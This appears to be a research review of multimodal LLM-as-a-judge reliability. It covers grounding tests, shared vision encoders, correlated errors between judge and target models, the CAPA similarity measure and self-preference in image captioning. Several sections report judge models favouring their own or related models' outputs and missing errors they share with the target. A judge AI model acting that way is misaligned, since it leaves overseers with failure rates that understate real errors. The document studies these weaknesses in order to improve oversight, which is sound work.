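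A judge that passes these tests may still miss small errors. A black or unrelated image is easy to recognise, but a search needs a judge that can detect one wrong detail in an otherwise accurate answer. Gemini 3 Pro did very well on these tests, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed many of the subtler errors in FOCUS.

### Ignoring the image or misreading it

Another test edits the image so that a false statement becomes true. Suppose a response says a bar in a chart is at 40 when it is at 30. If the bar is redrawn at 40, a judge that uses the image should stop marking the response wrong. The verdict grounding score is the rate at which verdicts change after edits like this, minus the rate at which they change when the image is re-encoded with the same content. A judge that ignores the image scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1.

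Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, point out that a judge may get a low grounding score either because it ignored the image or because it tried to read the redrawn bar and failed. They therefore add a second test on the original image, which measures how often the judge scores a correct response above one with a planted visual error.

The two tests can give opposite results. On 22 science questions, Llama 3.2 Vision recognised the planted error every time but had a grounding score of 0. Someone who saw only the grounding score would have rejected it as a judge that never looks at the image. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the nine judges, averaged 0.87 on the error test and 0.70 on grounding, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.50 and 0.20.

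A judge can do well on the error test without using the image if the wording reveals which response is wrong. Even when the wording doesn't, a judge that guessed could be right as much as half the time, so Claude's average of 0.50 is weak evidence that it used the image.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, separate the two explanations more directly. They gave judges a correct response and a copy with a visual error but equally plausible reasoning. Whenever a judge ranked the pair wrongly, they checked whether it could answer the visual question on its own. They counted the mistake as misperception if it couldn't, and as response anchoring if it could, meaning that the judge followed the response even though it could read the image correctly.

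| Judge | Misperception | Response anchoring | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Flex-Judge-7B after further training | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

For each of the three judges, more than half of the errors were on details the judge could read when asked directly. The true share may be a little lower, because a lucky guess on the direct question counts as reading the detail correctly. Cai, Wang and colleagues likewise found that a plausible explanation attached to an answer can sway multimodal judges (*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, 2026).

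### Training judges on visual errors

The last row of the table comes from Park and colleagues' attempt to fix the problem through training. They took about 3,000 correct responses and made two worse versions of each. In the first, a model changed a visual detail, such as a colour, a count or a position, but left the reasoning unchanged, much as Chen and colleagues did for their benchmark. In the second, it damaged the reasoning as well.

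During training, the judge ranks all three versions. It receives a reward of 1 for the correct order, 2/3 if two neighbours are swapped, 1/3 if the order is further off and 0 if it is reversed. The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same item and makes the better ones more likely. The version with only a visual error matters most, because a judge that relies on the text has little basis for ranking it below the correct response.

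The gains were smaller on MLLM-as-a-Judge, where the responses are ordinary model outputs. With ties excluded, accuracy at choosing the better of two responses rose from 62.3% to 64.5% for Flex-Judge and from 66.3% to 69.1% for a second judge, Qwen3-VL-4B. The correlation between Flex-Judge's scores and human scores rose from 0.404 to 0.466.

Park and colleagues conclude that their judges match GPT-4o on this last measure, since GPT-4o scored 0.439. But the two averages seem to be calculated differently. GPT-4o's figure is the plain mean of its correlations on the benchmark's 14 datasets. The same calculation gives about 0.35 for the trained Flex-Judge, up from 0.30 before training but still below GPT-4o.

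Any extra training would probably have produced most of the improvement in this correlation. In a separate comparison with 10,000 training examples, training on ordinary pairs of better and worse responses raised the correlation from 0.404 to 0.454. Training on the planted visual errors instead raised it to 0.458, and adding the ranking reward raised it to 0.476.

The gain was larger on the test that isolates visual errors, where Flex-Judge's error rate fell from 23.5% to 14.3%. But the errors in that test resembled those in training, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to mistakes that a target model makes unprompted.

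### Errors that sound plausible

Target models rely on the same expectations as judges do. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested models on pictures of familiar things with something changed, such as a puma with five legs. The models counted correctly only 17% of the time, and about 75% of their answers would have been right for the unaltered subject. When asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", they were always right about the original pictures but only 25% of the time about the altered ones.

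A target's answer that the puma has four legs is wrong but plausible. A judge that relies on the text will accept it, and a judge that uses the image may still count four legs, because both the judge and the target have learned from text that pumas have four legs. They can share this bias even if they have no components in common. Ordinary pictures can also lead to plausible errors, as Saito and colleagues' captions showed.

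This can skew the results of a search. Suppose that 80 of a target's 100 errors sound plausible and 20 sound odd. A judge that relies mostly on the text catches all 20 odd errors but only 20 of the plausible ones. Its sensitivity is 40%, and all 60 errors it misses sound plausible. Half of the real errors it flags are odd, so people reading the flags would conclude that the target makes odd and plausible errors about equally often, although only a fifth of its errors are odd.

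The same judge would have a sensitivity of 62.5% on a test set with equal numbers of plausible and odd errors. A test for this weakness therefore needs to include pictures in which the expected answer is false, such as the five-legged puma, and report the judge's sensitivity on them separately.

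## Does sharing a vision encoder hide the target's failures from the judge?

A target and a judge can make the same mistake without sharing any components, for example because both expect a puma to have four legs. A shared vision encoder could cause more of these shared mistakes. If the encoder produces nearly the same vectors for a dog facing left and one facing right, any language model attached to it will struggle to tell them apart. The number of failures this hides depends on how often the target and the judge are wrong about the same inputs.

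### How shared errors become misses

Suppose every question has two possible answers, such as "left" and "right". The judge answers each question itself, and the pipeline flags the target's answer whenever it differs from the judge's. The answers differ when only one model is wrong, but when both are wrong they match and the pipeline misses the error. The miss rate is therefore the share of the target's errors on which the judge is also wrong.

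Let e be the target's error rate, j the judge's error rate and phi the correlation between their errors. By the definition of phi, both are wrong on a share

b = ej + phi · √(e(1 − e) · j(1 − j))

of the questions. Dividing by e gives

miss rate = j + phi · √(j(1 − j)(1 − e) / e).

When the errors are independent, phi is 0 and the miss rate is j. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 questions if each model errs on 20% of them.

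| | phi = 0 | phi = 0.25 | phi = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors flagged | 160 | 120 | 80 |
| False alarms | 160 | 120 | 80 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Half of the flagged answers are real errors in every column, so people who check only those answers can't see that the miss rate has tripled. They might notice that there are fewer flags, but that could also happen because the models make fewer errors. If both models erred on only 8.8% of the questions, independently of each other, there would again be 160 flags, half of them real, but only about 8 missed errors instead of 120. Someone has to read answers that the judge passed to tell the two situations apart. About 14 out of 100 of these would be wrong if the judge had missed 120 errors, compared with about 1 if it had missed 8.

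Precision can rise even as the judge misses more of the target's errors. If the target errs on 20% of the questions and the judge on 10%, raising phi from 0 to 0.5 increases the miss rate from 10% to 40% and precision from 69% to 86%. Precision rises because more of the judge's mistakes fall on questions the target also gets wrong, where they can't cause false alarms.

The same phi also raises the miss rate more when the target's errors are rare. If the target errs on 1% of the questions and the judge errs on 20%, a phi of 0.1 raises the miss rate to 60%. A correlation that looks negligible on a balanced benchmark may therefore matter in a search for rare failures.

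With more than two possible answers, both models can be wrong and still disagree, and the pipeline then flags the error. If they give the same wrong answer in a fraction *a* of the cases where both are wrong, the miss rate is *a* times the rate for two answers. With four options and wrong answers picked at random, *a* is 1/3, and the 60% in the table falls to 20%. But when the errors have a common cause, *a* is close to 1. For example, two models that have both learned that pumas have four legs will both answer "four", however many other answers are possible.

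The formula also assumes that the judge answers before it sees the target's answer. A judge that sees the target's answer first may be influenced by it and miss more errors for reasons unrelated to the encoder.

### Pairs of images that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* provided the first evidence that a weakness in an encoder shows up in the models built on it. Its questions are based on pairs of images, drawn from the large image collections ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, that have nearly the same vector in CLIP but clearly different vectors in DINOv2. These are called CLIP-blind pairs because CLIP has probably failed to encode what distinguishes at least one image in each pair from the other.

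The resulting benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing would earn 25%. GPT-4V got 38.7% of the pairs right, and Gemini was the only other model to beat guessing. A model can score below 25% by giving the same answer for both images, as we would expect if it can't tell them apart.

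To connect these failures to CLIP, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation, counting and colour. They tested CLIP-type encoders directly on 15 pairs for each pattern, in which the encoder had to match two images with two short descriptions. They then correlated CLIP's scores on the nine patterns with each vision-language model's scores. The last column below adds an approximate 95% confidence interval for each correlation, based on nine points.

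| Model | Correlation with CLIP | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.87 | 0.49 to 0.97 |
| Bard | 0.79 | 0.26 to 0.95 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.11 to 0.94 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.71 | 0.09 to 0.93 |
| GPT-4V | 0.31 | −0.45 to 0.81 |

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP both contain a CLIP encoder, and both have correlations with CLIP above 0.7. But the intervals are so wide that InstructBLIP's true correlation could be close to zero, and GPT-4V's could be as high as InstructBLIP's. Bard and Gemini, whose encoders Google had not disclosed, correlate with CLIP about as strongly as the two models known to use it. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that closed models inherit CLIP's limitations. It could also mean that some patterns are hard for every model, whatever its encoder.

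CLIP's own scores are noisy too, since one pair out of 15 changes a score by almost 7 points. Tong and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's CLIP that differ mainly in image resolution. On colour, one scored 53.3% and the other 20.0%. Across the nine patterns, the two versions' published scores have a correlation of only 0.21. If one version's scores barely predict which patterns the other will find difficult, CLIP's correlation of 0.87 with LLaVA-1.5 is partly luck. Even a reliable correlation over patterns would not be a phi, because two models can both do badly on orientation while failing on different pairs.

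MMVP includes only pairs that DINOv2 separates, so it has none that both CLIP and DINOv2 confuse. If both encoders lose some detail, MMVP has no questions about it, and a judge built on DINOv2 will look better on MMVP than it would in a search.

Despite this advantage, DINOv2 did not fix the problem. Tong and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA that differed only in the mixture of CLIP and DINOv2 vectors they received.

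| Vectors given to LLaVA | MMVP pairs correct | Score for following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| Half CLIP, half DINOv2 | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| One quarter CLIP, three quarters DINOv2 | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| DINOv2 only | 13.4% | 68.5 |

The version with only DINOv2 failed on 86.6% of the pairs, even though DINOv2's vectors for the two images in each pair are very different. The CLIP version failed on 94.5%. The overlap between their failures must therefore be at least 81% of all pairs, or about 86% of the pairs that the CLIP version got wrong.

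That doesn't mean a DINOv2 judge would have missed 86% of the CLIP version's errors. If the target answers "left" for both dogs in a pair and the judge answers "right" for both, each fails the pair, but they disagree on both images. The pipeline would then flag one real error and one false alarm. The DINOv2 version was worse at following instructions, which may have made it get some answers wrong. Still, most of the failures remained after the encoder changed.

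### Newer scores

Scores on MMVP have risen since its release almost three years ago. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) tested six open models and scored individual questions instead of pairs, so guessing would earn 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered 75% correctly, Qwen3-VL-8B 63%, LLaVA-NeXT 62%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 55%, LLaVA-1.5 53% and Idefics3 51%. Answers that could not be read as one of the options did not count. A score of 75% on questions corresponds to between 50% and 75% on pairs, which puts the best of these models well ahead of GPT-4V in 2023. The weakest are close to guessing.

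A search turned up no MMVP scores for the newest closed models, but they still make mistakes on a more recent benchmark, *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on its three groups of tasks ranged from 66% to 84%, and GPT-5's from 42% to 71%. These figures don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the encoders.

### One encoder in several models

A better way to test how an encoder limits a model is to keep the encoder fixed and change everything else. In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) compared CLIP with three vision-language models that contain the same CLIP encoder with its weights unchanged. The task was to match images with descriptions. CLIP chose the description with the highest cosine similarity to the image. The researchers asked the other models whether the image showed the description and used the probability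 of "Yes" as the score.

The table gives the share of pairs that each model got entirely right. The first two rows come from What'sUp, a set of photographs in which one object is, for example, to the left or right of another. Guessing would score 25% in every row.

| Test | CLIP itself | LLaVA-1.5 | Phi-3-V | LLaMA-3-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right of an object | 1.9% | 93.2% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
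| In front of or behind an object | 7.8% | 52.9% | 26.5% | 47.1% |
| MMVP | 14.0% | 36.0% | 30.7% | 50.0% |

Three models using CLIP's encoder nearly always distinguished left from right, although CLIP itself almost never did. The encoder's output must therefore have contained the information, but CLIP's way of comparing images with texts failed to use it.

The difference comes partly from which vectors each model uses. The encoder produces one summary vector for the whole image and 576 vectors for its patches. CLIP compares only the summary vector with the text, while LLaVA uses the patch vectors. When Li and colleagues trained a LLaVA that received only the summary vector, its score on left and right fell to 8.7%, from 68.9% in their own scaled-down retraining of LLaVA-1.5. Training CLIP further didn't close the gap, even when the training texts included deliberately reversed descriptions,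 such as "on the right" for an object on the left.

This weakens the argument from CLIP-blind pairs. The search for them most likely compared summary vectors, and two images with nearly identical summaries can still have different patches. High CLIP similarity is good evidence that CLIP will confuse two images, but weaker evidence that a language model reading the patches must confuse them too.

The MMVP row also limits how many failures a shared encoder can hide. LLaMA-3-V got 50.0% of the pairs right and Phi-3-V got 30.7%. So LLaMA-3-V was right and Phi-3-V wrong on at least 19.3% of all pairs, which is at least 28% of Phi-3-V's failures. As a judge, LLaMA-3-V could have caught errors in those pairs despite having the same encoder. LLaMA-3-V failed on the other half of the pairs, and the encoder may be the cause there.

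### The same mistakes with different encoders

Zhang approached the question from the other side, with models whose encoders differ. The two LLaVA models use CLIP, Idefics3 uses SigLIP, and the Qwen models use encoders that their developers trained separately. Zhang wanted to know whether these models ignore the same parts of the same images. The method has three steps:

1. Take the main noun phrase from the question, such as "the spoon", and use an object detector to find the matching region of the image.
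2. Blur that region and leave the rest of the image as it was.
3. Compare the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer before and after the blur.

The Visual Sensitivity Index is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the sets are identical and grows as they differ more. Zhang calls a model insensitive on a question when the index is below 0.05. Across the six models and three benchmarks (POPE, MMVP and HallusionBench, which includes charts and visual illusions), the models were insensitive on 40% to 97% of the questions.

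This does not mean that the models ignored the images. In a check on 200 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to blurring on about 42% when only the relevant region was blurred, but on 6% when the whole image was blurred. A model can often infer an object from its surroundings, and blurring an object does not hide its color.

The models tended to be insensitive on the same questions. The Spearman correlation between two models' rankings of the questions by sensitivity averaged 0.40, and 0.37 for models from different families. Neither number should be used in the miss-rate formula, because a model that is insensitive on a question isn't necessarily wrong on it. On MMVP, Qwen3-VL answered 15% of questions wrong in the fifth where it was least sensitive, and 25% in the fifth where it was most sensitive.

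The evidence on shared errors is more direct but much scarcer. Across three benchmarks, Zhang found 11 questions that Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B all answered wrongly with high confidence, and that were among the questions to which each model was least sensitive. The errors included denying the presence of an object in plain view and misreading the colours of simple shapes. In the six examples Zhang published, each model's confidence in its wrong answer was above 0.99.

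Eleven is a small number out of roughly a thousand questions, but a rough calculation from the models' separate error rates gives less than one if their errors and insensitivity were independent. On yes-or-no questions, all three models must have given the same wrong answer. If any of them had judged another by answering the question itself, it would have missed the error.

The cause of the overlap is unclear for two reasons. First, two of the three models come from the Qwen family, so they may share training data and tendencies. Second, the encoders are more alike than their names suggest, because according to Zhang all of them were trained to match images with text. None of the six models used an encoder like DINOv2, which was trained without captions. Zhang suggests that this shared training method determines which details the models miss, but hard questions or misleading context would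 produce the same overlap.

Zhang also argues that the encoders' output contained the missing information but the language models failed to use it. The evidence comes from 83 images on which Qwen3-VL was insensitive. For each of the six models, Zhang trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the encoder's output, to tell blurred images from clean ones. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, while the models' top answers changed on 2% to 11% of the images. Zhang subtracts the second number from the first and reports a gap of 66 to 71 percentage points.

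The subtraction exaggerates the gap, since random guessing would already make the probe right half the time. More importantly, the probe only detects blur. An encoder can register that part of an image is blurred without recording which way the dog in it was facing. And if the model's answer was correct and the blurred image still supports it, the answer should not change. So these results don't establish whether the information needed for a correct answer reached the language model.

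### Evidence that the model encodes but doesn't use

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) built a probe to check whether a model's internal vectors contained evidence for the right answer when the model answered wrongly. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B multiple-choice questions, such as "What is the color of the traffic light?", about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs.

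The probe relies on the order in which these models read their input. The image vectors come before the question, and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the vectors at the image positions depend on the image alone in every layer of the language model. The probe, called VELens, works as follows:

1. At each layer, it takes the vectors for the patches that cover the object and applies the language model's output step to them, as if they were about to produce a word. This ranks the whole vocabulary for each patch.
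2. It calculates the share of the competing words that rank below the correct one. If the traffic light is red and "red" ranks above "green", "blue" and all the other colours on the list, the score for that patch is 1.
3. It averages the scores over the patches, which gives one number per layer.
4. A logistic regression, trained on attributes that human annotators had marked as present or absent, turns these numbers into a verdict on whether the evidence is there.

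A separate probe checks that the model has located the object. An error counts as a failure to use evidence only if both probes give a positive result. Together, they separated present from absent attributes well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. (This is the chance that a randomly chosen present attribute gets a higher score than a randomly chosen absent one.)

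By this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's occurred even though the evidence was there. Veikherman and colleagues also worked out lower bounds that allow for mistakes by the probe. They added noise to the object in each image, enough to weaken the evidence but not to change the correct answer, and ran the probe again. Their bound is

share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − (share with no evidence found in the original image) / (share with no evidence found after adding noise).

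For LLaVA, the probe found no evidence in 15.6% of the errors, and the published bound implies that this rose to about 69% with noise. The argument rests on the assumption that when evidence is truly missing from the original image, the probe finds none at least 69% of the time. If so, evidence is truly missing in at most 15.6 / 69, or 22.5%, of the errors. In at least 77.5%, then, LLaVA had the evidence and didn't use it. The corresponding figure for Qwen is 61.0%.

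Nobody can check this assumption directly. It would fail if the probe could guess the attribute from the object's identity. A patch that represents a table may favour the word "wood" whether or not the encoder recorded the material, and noise that obscures the table would remove that clue along with any evidence of the material. The probe would then find false evidence more often in the original images than in the noisy ones, and the true share could be below the bound.

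The probe's standard for evidence is also fairly loose. If "red" outranks nine of the ten other colours and only "orange" ranks higher, the score is 0.9, and the probe may well count the evidence for red as present. It is debatable whether a model that answers "orange" here has failed to use what it encoded or has encoded something ambiguous. A few of the errors may not be errors. To simplify the labels, Veikherman and colleagues merged "off white" into grey and "octagonal" into triangular, so a model that calls an off-white wall white is counted as wrong.

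A second experiment supports their interpretation. They increased the language model's attention to the object by a factor of about seven and asked the question again. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not, so the probe does identify errors that are easier to repair without a new encoder. But about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, even though the researchers had directed the model's attention to the object.

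The results cover only colour, material and shape, and colour is one of the details that encoders capture best. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, larger encoders and more training data improved the scores on just two of the nine patterns, colour and the state of an object. The best CLIP-type encoder matched only 26.7% of the orientation pairs. The 84.4% and the CLIP-blind pairs therefore don't contradict each other, since an encoder may record that a dog is brown but not which way it faces. Extending the probe to relations such as "left of" would need evidence from more than one region, and Veikherman and colleagues leave that to future work.

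### What to look for in a judge

These results put a rough ceiling on what a different encoder can achieve. If the evidence was missing in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors and 30.0% of Qwen's, a judge with the same encoder lacks it in those cases too, and can be right only by guessing or by inferring the answer from context. Even at the upper bounds of 22.5% and 39.0%, the encoder would account for less than half of the errors. For the rest, a judge with the same encoder and a better language model could in principle give the right answer, as LLaMA-3-V did on many of the pairs that Phi-3-V failed. The encoder's share is probably larger on questions about direction or viewpoint.

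Giving the judge a different encoder removes only one source of shared error. The judge's language model may still fail to use the same evidence as the target, and for the same reason, such as a strong prior about pumas. It may also have been trained on the same captions, which seldom mention direction. And if the judge attends little to the image, as Zou and colleagues found, changing the encoder makes little difference.

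A direct test would keep the judge's language model and training the same, change only its encoder, and compare how many of the target's errors each version misses. Ideally, it would include targets with each encoder, to separate the effect of sharing an encoder from the effect of having a better one. A search found no such experiment. The LLaVA versions with different mixtures of CLIP and DINOv2 come close, but Tong and colleagues tested them only as targets and reported only overall scores. The DASH results give only averages for Prismatic with a CLIP encoder and with a SigLIP encoder, which don't show whether each version agreed more often with targets that had the same encoder.

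Without such a test, accuracy is the safer basis for choosing a judge. Suppose a judge with the target's encoder errs on 20% of two-answer questions, the target also errs on 20%, and phi is 0.5. The judge then misses 60% of the target's errors. A replacement with a different encoder that errs on 30% of the questions would miss 67%, even if it lowered phi to 0.4. It would have to lower phi below about 0.33 to miss fewer errors than the original judge, and it would still raise more false alarms. If two judges are equally accurate, the one whose encoder differs from the target's is the better choice, and its advantage is probably greatest for details that captions rarely mention.

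## Does a shared model family or shared training data hide them?

A judge with a different vision encoder may still share the target's language model, developer or training data. These links can hide the target's failures in two ways. One is shared error, where the target and the judge give the same false answer. The other is self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs, which may extend to outputs from related models. Both lower the reported failure rate, but they need different remedies.

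Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 10 and a pipeline flags every answer that scores below 6. The judge usually gives correct answers a 7 and wrong ones a 4. If it adds 3 points to every answer from its own model family, that family's wrong answers get a 7 and pass. But the family's correct answers now get a 10, so raising its threshold to 8 would catch the wrong ones again. Real self-preference may be less uniform, and a bonus that went only to wrong answers would be harder to undo.

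Now suppose that the judge adds no bonus but misreads the same dogs as the target. When the target answers "left" for a dog facing right, the judge gives the answer a 7, the same score it would give a correct one, so no threshold can separate the two. The judge also gives a 4 to any model that correctly answers "right".

Asking the judge the question without showing it the target's answer can separate the two effects, as Park and colleagues did to separate misperception from response anchoring. If the judge gives the same wrong answer, it shares the target's error. If it answers correctly but still passes the target's wrong answer, something about that answer swayed it, possibly its resemblance to the judge's own outputs. Without such a test, a preference like the one GPT-5.4 showed for its own answers in *VIABLE* could come from either effect, or from the judge's answers being better.

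### How often two models give the same wrong answer

The largest measurements of shared error come from text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

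| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

They also had 20 models rate how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairs, and compared some of the ratings with human ones. Again, the models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same pairs.

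The percentages in the table correspond to *a* in the miss-rate formula, which is how often the target and the judge give the same answer when both are wrong. In the earlier example, with four options and random wrong answers, *a* was a third and the miss rate was 20%. If *a* is 60%, the miss rate rises to 36%.

Agreeing on wrong answers more often than chance doesn't prove that the models learned the mistake from the same source. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two people who had half-learned a subject would also tend to choose the same ones. Whatever the cause, a judge in a pipeline will miss an error that it shares with the model it checks.

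Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs agree most on wrong answers. The table shows how many percentage points each factor added.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.6 |

On HELM, which includes many of the large commercial models, two accurate models from different companies share more wrong answers than two average models from the same company. For the résumé ratings, the effect of sharing a company was too small to distinguish from zero. Choosing a judge from another company therefore helps only a little.

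Wrong answer keys could explain part of the effect of accuracy on agreement, because they account for a larger share of the supposed failures when models are strong. If two strong models both give the true answer to those questions, both are marked wrong with the same answer every time. Measured agreement would then rise with accuracy even if the stronger models shared no more real errors.

Company names are also an imperfect guide to which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Llama 3.2 90B Vision, a vision-language model, and Llama 3.1 70B, a related text-only model, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Adding vision had left the language model's mistakes on text questions almost unchanged. A target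 and a judge built on the same language model could therefore share many errors of knowledge even if their encoders differ. The leaderboard questions contained no images, so the result doesn't show how often such a pair would misread the same picture.

### How shared errors distort a failure rate

Kim and colleagues also tested the most accurate model from each company as a judge, counting another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's. This scoring method overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones.

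The overstatement comes from wrong answers that match the judge's own. The understatement comes from false alarms, which affect a stronger model more because it correctly answers more of the questions that the judge gets wrong.

A made-up example shows both effects. The judge gets 20% of 1,000 questions wrong, and its errors correlate with each target's at phi = 0.3. When the judge and a target both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

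| | Strong target | Equally accurate target | Weak target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 100 | 200 | 600 |
| Real errors flagged | 66 | 147 | 493 |
| False alarms | 144 | 112 | 21 |
| Reported failures | 210 | 259 | 514 |
| Share of real errors missed | 34% | 26% | 18% |

The judge reports twice as many failures as the strong target really has, because it marks some correct answers as wrong. It also misses a larger share of this target's errors than of the other targets' errors, and the errors it misses are the ones it shares with the target. A judge can therefore overstate the failure rate and still miss real errors.

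The judge also understates the gap between targets. The weak target has six times as many errors as the strong one, but only about two and a half times as many by the judge's count. Kim and colleagues recommend using true answers to calibrate the error rate separately for each pair of judge and target.

### CAPA, a measure of similarity

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so raw agreement says little about whether they share mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) that removes this effect. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

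CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

CAPA measures observed agreement on a question as the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. It calculates this by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products. It then averages the results over all questions.

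The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and each question has n options, then

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1).

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both happen to choose the same wrong option.

If two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions and always give their chosen option a probability of 1, their expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813. If they agree on 85% of the questions, their CAPA is only 0.20. For two such models that are each right on half the questions, the expected agreement is 0.333, and the same 85% gives a CAPA of 0.78. The weaker pair's CAPA is higher because they must share many wrong answers to agree that often, while the stronger pair agrees mostly because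 both models are right.

Phi also adjusts for the models' accuracy, but it counts two different wrong answers as a shared failure. CAPA counts them as a disagreement, which suits a pipeline that flags the target model's answer whenever it differs from the judge's.

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. They used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark covering 14 subjects. Each of 39 target models answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. From the multiple-choice answers, they computed the similarity between each target and judge, measured by CAPA. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing a reference answer.

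Judges tended to mark a larger share of answers as right when the target model was more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because capable targets resemble capable judges and also get more answers right. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy on the multiple-choice version, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge.

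Model judges' preference for models similar to themselves has been called affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer applicants like themselves. But shared errors are enough to produce it, because the judges marked the answers using their own knowledge and could accept a wrong answer if they would have made the same mistake.

The control for accuracy is also incomplete, because the judges marked free-text answers and the control used multiple-choice ones. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). This looks like favouritism within a family, but the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models did unusually well in free text, so some of the smaller Qwen's advantage may come from better answers.

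Goel and colleagues checked the judges' scores by giving five models the correct answers and taking their majority vote on whether each free-text response was correct. Most judges ranked the targets in roughly the same order as this vote but passed too many wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B passed too many even from weak targets. Qwen2.5-72B caught the mistakes of weak targets well but became too lenient as the targets grew stronger and more similar to it.

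We would expect this if judges and the models they evaluate share errors, but the evidence is only correlational. Goel and colleagues note that proving causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA, and harder questions explained little of the increase. If the trend has continued, a judge from another family offers less protection now than it did with 2024 models. But this study and the one by Kim and colleagues cover only text, so neither measures how often two models misread the same image.

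### Self-preference in image captioning

For vision, the most extensive evidence concerns self-preference. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 vision-language models each caption the same 4,500 photographs in one sentence. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human captions as references and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

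The raw scores are hard to compare. DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average of 0.819 out of 1 and Molmo only 0.490, and some models wrote better captions than others. The method, Philautia-Eval (from the Greek for self-love), removes both differences in two steps:

1. It takes the average scores that one judge gave to each captioner, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. This removes differences in how strict the judges are and how widely they spread their scores.
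2. It does the same with the results for each captioner across all the judges. This removes differences in quality, as measured by the judges as a group.

The next table applies the steps to three invented models, A, B and C. Each cell lists the scores from judges A, B and C in that order.

| Captions by | Average scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95, 50, 80 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.58, −1.15, 0.58 |
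| B | 90, 70, 60 | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 1.00, −1.00 |
| C | 85, 30, 70 | −1, −1, 0 | −0.58, −0.58, 1.15 |

Judge C gives its own captions the middle of its three scores, while the other two judges both put C's captions last, so C's possible bias shows only when its scores are compared with theirs. After the second step, C has the highest self-score of the three models, at 1.15.

In the real data, all 12 models had positive self-scores, with or without references. If each score were as likely to be negative as positive, all 12 would be positive by chance only about once in 4,000 times. Without references, the self-scores ranged from 0.86 for Molmo to 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B, with GPT-4o at 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.84. References lowered GPT-4o's self-score to 0.55 but raised Gemini's to 2.64, so they don't reliably lower self-scores.

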